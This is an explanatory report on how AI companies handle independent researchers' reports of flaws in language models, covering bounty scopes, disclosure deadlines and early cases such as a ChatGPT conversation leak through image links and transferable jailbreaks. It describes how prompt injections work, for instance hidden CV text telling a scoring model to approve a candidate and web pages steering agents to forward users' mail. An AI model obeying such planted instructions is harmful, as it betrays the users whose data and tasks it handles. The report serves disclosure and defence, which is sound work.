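# How AI companies respond when independent researchers report vulnerabilities in language models, 2023 to 2026

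## What is a vulnerability in a language model, and how is one reported?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot put such a model behind a chat window or connect it to other software. A vendor is a company that makes or sells the model or the product, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Vendors test their models before release, but outsiders keep finding ways to make the products leak data, follow a stranger's instructions or write what they should refuse to write. Many of these outsiders report what they find. Some vendors fix the problem and pay the finder. Others fix it without telling anyone, reply that the model works as intended, or send only an automated email.

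Software companies have handled vulnerability reports for decades. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a model's misbehaviour should go through the same procedure, which depends on how a vulnerability is defined. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes vulnerability reports to all the vendors they affect and publishes notes on them. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The CVE programme, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier so that users and scanning tools can track it, has a narrower definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that the programme requires a weakness that, when exploited, damages the confidentiality, integrity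 or availability of a component. A chatbot that writes an insulting poem on request does not meet this definition, because it leaks no data, corrupts no file and stays online.

Researchers therefore use a broader term, "flaw". In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a common reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. From here on, "vulnerability" means a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm.

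### Software faults, prompt injections and jailbreaks

Some flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced this to a bug in an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch stored user data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next user of the same connection could receive the data meant for the previous one. A web shop could have had the same fault. The bug may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and tested the repair extensively.

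In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees a normal CV and a good score. Prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it has tools to read mail, run code or act on other systems. In an example from Fortune (2025), a web page with hidden instructions could make an agent pass on its user's emails.

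In a jailbreak, the user is the one working against the safeguards. For example, if a school's homework assistant should refuse to swear and a pupil finds a wording that makes it swear, that wording is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) worry mainly about universal jailbreaks that get models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. The people harmed by such help are probably not the vendor's customers, unlike the user of a hijacked agent or the ChatGPT subscriber whose card details leaked.

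### Why a model does not take a patch

OpenAI's engineers could trace how a cancelled request exposed one user's data to another and fix the fault, which is rarely possible with prompt injections and jailbreaks.

Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that one unwanted email got through is nearly worthless, while a report of an easy way to get any email through is valuable. The finder therefore has to show how often a failure occurs or how to cause it. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the person who checks the report has to try more than once. If an attack works one time in ten, a checker who tries it three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it work.

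A fix usually lowers an attack's success rate without eliminating the attack. David C explains why by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw in SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. Current language models don't separate the two, and treat everything they are given as text from which to predict the next fragment. Training and filters can therefore make an injection less likely to succeed but may never rule it out. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post quoted by Fortune, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

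In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces figures showing that attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Making 15 attempts instead of one therefore raised the attacker's chances about tenfold against Opus 5 and more than sixfold against Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives about 3% for Opus 5 and 38% for Sol at 15 attempts. The measured values are lower, so the successes probably cluster in certain scenarios.

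A model's vulnerability also depends on where it is working, so a vendor could truthfully call the same model safe in one setting and unsafe in another. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With the safeguards on, that chance was 57.1%.

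On the other side, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of 129 browser test scenarios succeeded against Opus 5. The figure comes from the system card Anthropic published with the model, and attackers could devise scenarios that were not tested. Still, the success rate is far lower than those of a few months earlier, and David C's argument is about how current models work, so it might not apply to a different design.

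A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and limit what it may do. David C recommends this above all, saying that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an injected instruction sends data out through a particular tool, the vendor can remove that tool, which closes the route permanently even though the model is still as easy to mislead. This approach helps less against jailbreaks, where the harmful thing is the text itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google, which they quote, describes the work as long-term and cross-disciplinary. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because blocking a reported technique is much easier than making a model resistant to unreported ones.

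The ChatGPT bug was in one library, and a patch from its maintainers fixed it for everyone. No single group can do that for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. As Longpre and colleagues note, recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to report to each affected vendor separately. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a finder who spots a problem in one system is usually not looking for the same weakness in others.

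Most people use models that run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can change them at any time. Cattell and colleagues write that users often cannot tell which version they have, and that nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a problem after the vendor fixes it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the mode and the access route to act on a report, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. The access route matters because Claude on a website, for example, may behave differently from Claude inside someone else's coding tool.

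### From discovery to publication

Software companies follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Older texts call this responsible disclosure. CERT/CC sums it up in two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should be done with the knowledge, and who else needs it?

The process starts when someone finds a vulnerability, who may be a professor, a security firm or a hobbyist. Testing a model can break the vendor's terms of use, so some vendors offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow the vendor's disclosure policy. This policy sets out what people may report, how to report it, and what protection they have.

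The private report goes to an email address, a web form or an outside platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, it pays for reports it accepts. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only 3 of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

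The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by validity and severity. Staff at the vendor or the platform try to reproduce the flaw, discard duplicates and reject reports that are out of scope, meaning that the vendor's rules exclude them from acceptance or payment. An attack that works only one time in ten is hard to reproduce at this stage. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume that anyone who took the time to write means well.

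If a report is valid, someone then rates its severity. Conventional software has a public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which converts the features of a vulnerability into a number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that vendors mostly grade jailbreak reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, and that a jailbreak one vendor rates as most severe may hardly matter to another. They may be biased, because they are campaigning for change and have had their own reports graded this way, but researchers cannot check a grade without knowing the criteria.

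The vendor now develops a fix, and ideally the finder confirms that it works. With ordinary software, every customer then has to install the patch. That is the main practical reason for a CVE and for an advisory, a public notice that a product had a vulnerability and which versions it affects. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, issue CVE identifiers, and MITRE, the non-profit corporation that manages the system, settles disputes. When a model runs on the vendor's own servers, customers have nothing to install. The vendor can make a silent fix, with no advisory and no CVE, and users will be just as well protected from then on, but they will not learn that they were exposed before. Cattell and colleagues found that CVEs for hosted services were rare, and in 2024 they could point to only two for machine-learning systems themselves rather than the code libraries around them.

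The last step is publication. Until then, the finder observes an embargo, an agreed period of silence. The length of the embargo is the longest-running dispute between researchers and vendors.

### How the embargo got a time limit

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, spread through the computers of the early internet. The Computer Emergency Response Team was formed in response on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the American defence research agency that funded the team, placed its coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon. The agency wanted a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, reasoning that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house.

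Even with a place to send reports, vendors and some researchers disagreed about when to publish them. Vendors wanted vulnerabilities kept secret until they had a patch, while these researchers thought vendors would produce one only under public pressure. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced a compromise. CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available, with exceptions for unusual cases. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (ZDNet UK, 2000) suggested that this might end a dispute of more than a decade. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline.

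The more common deadline today is 90 days, in large part because of Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Under the deadline, if a vendor delivers a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details unless a fix is due within 14 days. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. An unknown researcher may not see the same rate, since Project Zero understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over other people's. Since July 2025, as Willis (2025)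 announced, the team has also named the vendor and the product within about a week of each report. The 90-day deadline still applies, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports made to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Project Zero also publishes the details of bugs that vendors refuse to fix, reasoning that a bug the vendor does not consider a vulnerability needs no secrecy. It argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs helps attackers little, because an attacker typically needs skill to combine each one with others into a working attack. Neither argument applies well to a universal jailbreak. Anyone who can copy text may be able to use one, and publishing it is just as dangerous when the vendor has ruled jailbreaks out of scope. A researcher whose report is refused on those grounds can therefore no longer use a publication deadline to press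 the vendor for a fix.

### Whose reports count, and what to compare

An independent researcher is someone who tests a product without being employed, contracted or invited by its vendor. Academics, security firms, non-profits and private individuals can all qualify, as can anyone who enters an open bug bounty without an invitation. Contracted testers do not qualify, and neither do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute when they examine a model by arrangement with its vendor. These testers have a contact person and agreed terms before they find anything, so a vendor's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats strangers. The same people can do both kinds of testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for several vendors, and Barton-Cooper has also sent a vendor a jailbreak that nobody had asked him for.

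Comparing how vendors treat such reports requires the same five facts about each case, as far as the finder or vendor has disclosed them.

1. How long did the first human reply take? An automated receipt does not count.
2. How did the vendor classify the report? It may have accepted a vulnerability, passed the matter on as a problem with the model's content, or closed the report as a duplicate, as out of scope or as expected behaviour.
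3. Did the vendor fix the flaw, and who says so? A finder's retest is better evidence than a vendor's assurance, though with a model one failed retest may be luck, and a vendor may have closed one route while the weakness remains.
4. What did the vendor pay? Nothing can mean that it rejected the report, or that it accepted the report and has no bounty for that kind of flaw.
5. Did the vendor tell the public, by an advisory, a CVE or at least a release note? If the only account is the finder's own blog post, the fix was a silent one.

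## Which reports do AI companies say they accept?

How a vendor handles a report often depends on its disclosure policy. If the policy excludes jailbreaks, the person doing triage can close a jailbreak report within a minute, however dangerous the model's answer was. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which takes its title from Google's rules, surveyed the policies of 264 companies that build AI products.

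### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues started from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine categories of AI product, and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. The resulting list covered companies that make models, build applications on them or sell tools for training them. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they looked for a policy on the bounty platforms, in search results and in security.txt, a standard file where a website can give its security contact, and then checked the company's own site.

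Researchers found no way to report anything to 96 of the 264 AI vendors they studied (36%). Another 8% gave only an email address or a similar contact, 16% took reports without paying for them, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Earlier research they cite found bounties at 72% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies. Many AI vendors are young, and the researchers suspect that these put growth ahead of security procedures. Only 8% of the companies that make the models had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors, so the overall 36% describes smaller vendors better than it describes OpenAI or Google.

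Some vendors have a reporting channel but no rules about AI. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues divided these vendors' statements into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

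They then sorted all 264 vendors into three groups. The 46 vendors in the first group had clarified how they treat AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invited reports of AI flaws and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, had only added AI products or types of attack to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI, excluded AI issues from their bounties but gave another address for reporting them, without payment.

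The second group, of 115 vendors, had said nothing about AI. The paper calls the remaining 103 restrictive, which is a little misleading, because 96 are the vendors with no channel for any kind of report. Only seven had written policies excluding AI reports. They include the travel site Tripadvisor, whose December 2018 exclusion is the earliest AI-related change in the data, and the bank Nubank, which described its exclusion as temporary.

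Vendors whose policies do not mention AI vulnerabilities may still accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention them, yet Cursor had patched one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. Another 49 of these vendors used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include categories for flaws in language models. A researcher can file a report there without knowing whether the vendor wants it. The survey therefore probably understates what vendors accept in practice. It also could not include the rules of private, invitation-only programmes.

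### What the policies accept and exclude

The paper gives an acceptance rate for each type of flaw, but some rates are based on very few policies, so the counts are more informative.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
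| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 |

No policy excluded access to data, and most of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks or hallucinations excluded them. The order of the rows is more reliable than any single percentage. If one of the eight vendors that exclude jailbreaks had accepted them, the acceptance rate would have risen from 27% to 36%.

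Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy defined it by what the attacker gains. For example, if an email assistant obeys hidden instructions and forwards its user's mail to a stranger, the flaw is both a prompt injection, which 4 of 14 policies excluded, and unauthorized access to private data, which none excluded. A researcher reporting it would therefore do well to describe the stolen mail first and then explain the injection.

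Piao and colleagues take this pattern as support for the view that AI vulnerabilities need no special rules, since a leak of customer data matters equally whether it came through a database command or a prompt. A jailbreak is harder to present this way because it usually doesn't give the attacker anyone's data. On this view, Piao and colleagues say, the new thing about AI is how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent. They compare AI models to spell-checkers, which nobody expects vendors to stop from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. The comparison seems right for a model that writes insults on request, but it is less convincing for one that explains how to build a weapon, because that model gives the user new knowledge, while a spell-checker only corrects what the user already wrote.

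The same study compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the sampled vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. About 5% of the vendors accepted reports on such content through a security channel. The database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot that offends people than a leak that a vendor fixed quietly. The real share of content problems may therefore be lower, but they are still common.

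### The reasons vendors give

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact. Asana, which makes project management software, ruled out bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors said the supposed attack was expected behaviour. Five, including Meta, excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently, and four, including GitHub, considered the risk low enough to accept. Two said they could not patch such problems, and OpenAI wrote that they cannot "be fixed directly". Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible.

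Companies can fairly exclude a single hallucination as expected behaviour, because models are known to make things up and one more example gives engineers little to work with. Asking for reproducibility is also reasonable, although it disadvantages finders whose attacks succeed only some of the time. Google's argument about the user's own session holds when a pupil gets a homework assistant to swear, but not when a universal jailbreak produces weapons advice, because that advice could harm people outside the session.

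Vendors can usually block a jailbreak that has been reported to them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, but not one they never hear about. The claim that vendors cannot fix these flaws directly is therefore only partly true. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a separate channel and let outside researchers study the data, though they do not ask vendors to bring these problems into scope.

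Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws usually pay the same rewards for them as for other software flaws. The study found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, and 20 of these used the same scale as for any other software. Four paid less. Nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because the vendor regarded the AI product as a core asset, but none of these nine paid more than the maximum reward for a conventional vulnerability.

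The policies that mention AI were also more specific about the vendor's own duties. About 65% of them included a commitment on when the vendor would respond, compared with 31% of the policies that did not mention AI. These figures do not measure how many vendors kept their commitments.

### What the reporting forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems. Nine allow the person who found the flaw to publish after submitting a report, and eight share reports with other organisations or coordinate with them.

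Only four of the 12 systems belong to AI companies: one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI. The other eight belong to incident databases, government bodies and other organisations that collect reports about many companies' products. The comparison does not include Microsoft, Meta or xAI.

Of the four company forms, only Anthropic's on HackerOne lets the finder stay anonymous. OpenAI's form for reporting content was the only one with no provision for publishing reports or sharing them with others. Anthropic's bounty rules support the researcher's right to publish, but ask the researcher to wait for the company's written confirmation.

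Some fields on the reporting forms are optional. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has four compulsory fields, Anthropic's has five and Google's has eight or nine, while the form of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20 compulsory fields. Finders told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted simple forms, and recipients wanted enough detail to sort the reports. One detail recipients considered essential was whether the finder had already published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for it.

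It was often unclear which reports a company accepted, even to someone who read its documentation carefully. At OpenAI, more than one reporting route could cover the same kind of problem. A researcher who chooses the wrong one may have a report rejected even if the flaw is real.

### OpenAI: from a feedback form to a second bounty

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it offered $200 for minor findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. An early version of the rules on Bugcrowd excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and getting the model to write malicious code. It also excluded running code inside the sandbox, the isolated space in which ChatGPT is meant to run code. In the same rules, OpenAI told readers in capital letters to stop and not to skim, which suggests that many people had been sending such reports anyway.

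OpenAI's rules excluded model safety issues because, the company wrote, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and often need substantial research. People who found such issues were to report them through a feedback form, without payment. A content problem could still qualify if it also had a verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope, and OpenAI might occasionally reward academic research on model safety.

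In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the company's maximum security bounty would rise fivefold to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. The increase did not apply to reports of jailbreaks.

OpenAI (2026) made the larger change of scope on 25 March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information such as the model's hidden reasoning, and ways around account restrictions. Staff can move a report between the two bounties, which should help finders who submit to the wrong one. Piao and colleagues had classed OpenAI as a vendor that takes AI issues only through an unpaid back channel, which is no longer true for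 agents.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope for OpenAI's public programme. The company's examples of reports it does not want are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. For more serious content, it runs private programmes that researchers apply to join. One covers biological risks, and in 2026 OpenAI doubled that programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

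OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This makes triage much easier. If an attack works half the time, a checker who tries it three times has only a 12.5% chance of seeing it fail every time, compared with 73% for the attack in the earlier example that works one time in ten. But how easily OpenAI can confirm a flaw is only loosely related to how much damage the flaw can do. If a thousand agents read a web page with an injection that works one time in ten, it would hijack about a hundred of them, and the report would still not qualify.

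OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The argument for excluding model problems from the bounty in 2023 was that they lacked a discrete fix, and having one is now a condition for accepting some of them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum payment of $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible issues with clear recommendations for a fix. That is less than a tenth of the maximum for a conventional vulnerability.

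OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it assigns CVEs, which are public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Its policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software, but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. A researcher whose jailbreak report leads to a fix should therefore not expect a CVE from OpenAI.

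### Anthropic: payment for code, an email address for jailbreaks

Anthropic has changed who can be paid for a report more than which reports it accepts. For several years, researchers without an invitation could report conventional vulnerabilities to an unpaid programme. A December 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues, and directed jailbreak reports to a separate email address. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed the unpaid programme and sent everyone to its bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026).

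Anthropic's bounty rules from the same day still cover vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Reports of these still go to an email address, though not the one in the December copy. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days.

Prompt injection does not appear in these rules. An injection that gets a command past the security controls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks like a vulnerability in code. One that makes Claude give a false summary of a web page looks more like a content problem. Many attacks on agents fall somewhere between the two, so researchers have to guess which category applies. OpenAI's 50% threshold may be too strict, but researchers can test whether an attack meets it before writing a report.

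Anthropic's rules for Claude Code are more detailed. The company was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks permission to run a command. It still welcomed reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. A researcher could therefore find a real, previously unknown flaw and earn nothing. Anthropic also says users are responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs those files. It may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation.

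Anthropic was early in paying invited researchers for jailbreaks. When it announced a programme to do so in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later round that offered up to $25,000. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get one model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it, but that it pays nothing.

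Piao and colleagues put Anthropic among the nine vendors that actively support AI reports, and OpenAI in the back-channel group. In 2025, the difference mattered little in practice to an outside researcher with a jailbreak, because both companies excluded jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes and offered an address for reporting them without payment. The classification reflects how much guidance and encouragement a vendor publishes, so it is a poor guide to whether the vendor will accept a particular report.

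### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In 2023, seven years after academics published the first model extraction attack, Google and Microsoft became the first vendors in Piao and colleagues' data to say explicitly that they accepted reports of such attacks. Google said it accepted them because a model's architecture and weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be sensitive intellectual property. It also set up a separate track for misuse of a product's normal features, which it calls abuse risks.

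Google's AI programme now divides prompt attacks into four categories, and Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts three of them. Content violations must be reported elsewhere. In 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two alternatives inside Google's product, a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to describe a method of attack, as opposed to a particular bad answer. Google is therefore fairly generous to someone who can show that an injection harms another user, but offers very little to someone with a jailbreak.

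By August 2025, Microsoft had made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other vendor in the study, mostly to how it rates reports and how much it pays for them. It published a separate severity table for AI systems. Some of its definitions were strict. For example, it defined adversarial perturbation, a type of attack, as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, this would exclude an attack that works only nine times out of ten.

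Meta also appears among the active supporters. It explains that it pays less in some cases, such as when the exposed material was meant to be open to automated collection. By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta explicitly excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content. So did xAI, now called SpaceXAI, whose bounty rules direct "model issues" to a safety email address. Both companies' programmes concentrate on conventional security problems, such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts.

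The table sets out the most recent rules and payments on record for each vendor.

| Vendor and programme | Accepts | Excludes | Top payment | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and products | Model content with no separate security effect (early wording) | $100,000 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Reliable hijacking of agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | OpenAI and SecurityWeek, 2026 |
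| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (private) | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Other jailbreaks | $50,000 | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No maximum in the rules | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | Other jailbreaks | Unpaid | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
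| Google, AI bounty | Three of four categories of prompt attack | Jailbreaks and content violations | No confirmed figure | Longpre and colleagues and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Model extraction, adversarial perturbation | No confirmed rule on jailbreaks | No confirmed figure | Piao and colleagues, August 2025 |
| Meta | Conventional vulnerabilities, such as access to accounts | Jailbreaks and content issues | No confirmed figure | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
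| xAI | Conventional vulnerabilities, such as access to accounts | Model issues, which go to an email address | No confirmed figure | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |

Since 2023 these vendors have become clearer about how they treat reports of flaws that let an attacker use the product against its user, and OpenAI now pays for some reports that it would once have sent to a feedback form. Their policies on jailbreaks have changed much less. To be paid for reporting a jailbreak, researchers have to get into a private programme, and the one open programme in the table covers only one model and one kind of harm.

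### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has graded AI companies' safety practices since 2024, looked at bug bounties and disclosure in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. Its panel of outside experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

These grades cover risk assessment in general, not how a company treats people who report problems to it. The index explains a C+ as "uneven validity or elicitation" with "little external input". Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do in a test. A company could improve its grade by running better tests of its own without changing its reporting channel. The grades agree with the written rules to some extent, since the two companies with the lowest grades also offer little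 to anyone who reports a problem with a model's content. But Google has the same C+ as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which pay some invited researchers for jailbreaks that Google's bounty excludes.

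## How did companies answer the first reports, in 2023 and 2024?

On 9 April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak a user's conversation. ChatGPT would display images from any website, and a prompt injection could use this to send parts of the conversation to an attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger recalls that he reported the flaw by email because OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time.

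### A leak that stayed open for eight months

Rehberger had long discussions with OpenAI that April, but the company classified his report as "won't fix". In September he sent OpenAI a draft article describing further techniques and got only an automated response, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

The flaw became public in the meantime. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that Roman Samoilenko discovered it independently the same spring. By 14 April, the programmer Simon Willison had publicised Samoilenko's account in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

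Rehberger also reported the flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in May 2023 Microsoft changed a setting so that the page would no longer load such images. OpenAI made no change until December. That month Rehberger demonstrated the theft on a volunteer, and the next day he noticed that ChatGPT had begun checking image addresses before displaying the images. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he reports that the check let through 9 of his 36 test addresses and was missing from the iPhone app. Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, found it a bit weird that OpenAI had not blocked all outside images, as Microsoft had. OpenAI may have wanted to keep those images as a feature.

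OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained it in a paper in early 2026. Rehberger welcomed the paper and thinks attacks are now more complicated, but small amounts of data can still leak. The check protects only products whose developers remember to use it. The security firm PromptArmor found the same kind of leak in a part of OpenAI's platform meant for developers.

### Jailbreaks that transferred between companies

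In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a computer could automatically produce a practically unlimited number of jailbreaks. The researchers developed the jailbreaks on freely downloadable models and found that many also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. By trying several jailbreaks per request, they got GPT-3.5 to give harmful answers to 86.6% of requests, and GPT-4 and the first Claude to do so for about half.

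The attacks very rarely worked on Claude 2, but better training by Anthropic is not the only possible explanation. One of the downloadable models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so attacks developed on it probably suited ChatGPT best. Claude's website also seemed to filter requests before they reached the model.

The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The paper came out on Thursday 27 July, and Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the methods earlier that week. No company disputed the finding. Anthropic's spokesman told the newspaper that there was "more work to be done", OpenAI's said the company appreciated the disclosure, and Google's said that Bard already had guardrails of the kind the research called for and that Google would keep improving them.

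The companies then blocked the jailbreaks printed in the paper. WIRED reported that they had not found a general way to block such attacks, and that Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, had sent the magazine new jailbreaks that still worked on ChatGPT. The researchers had written that their examples would probably stop working, but that it was unclear whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. Specialists in image recognition had worked on a similar problem for about a decade without success.

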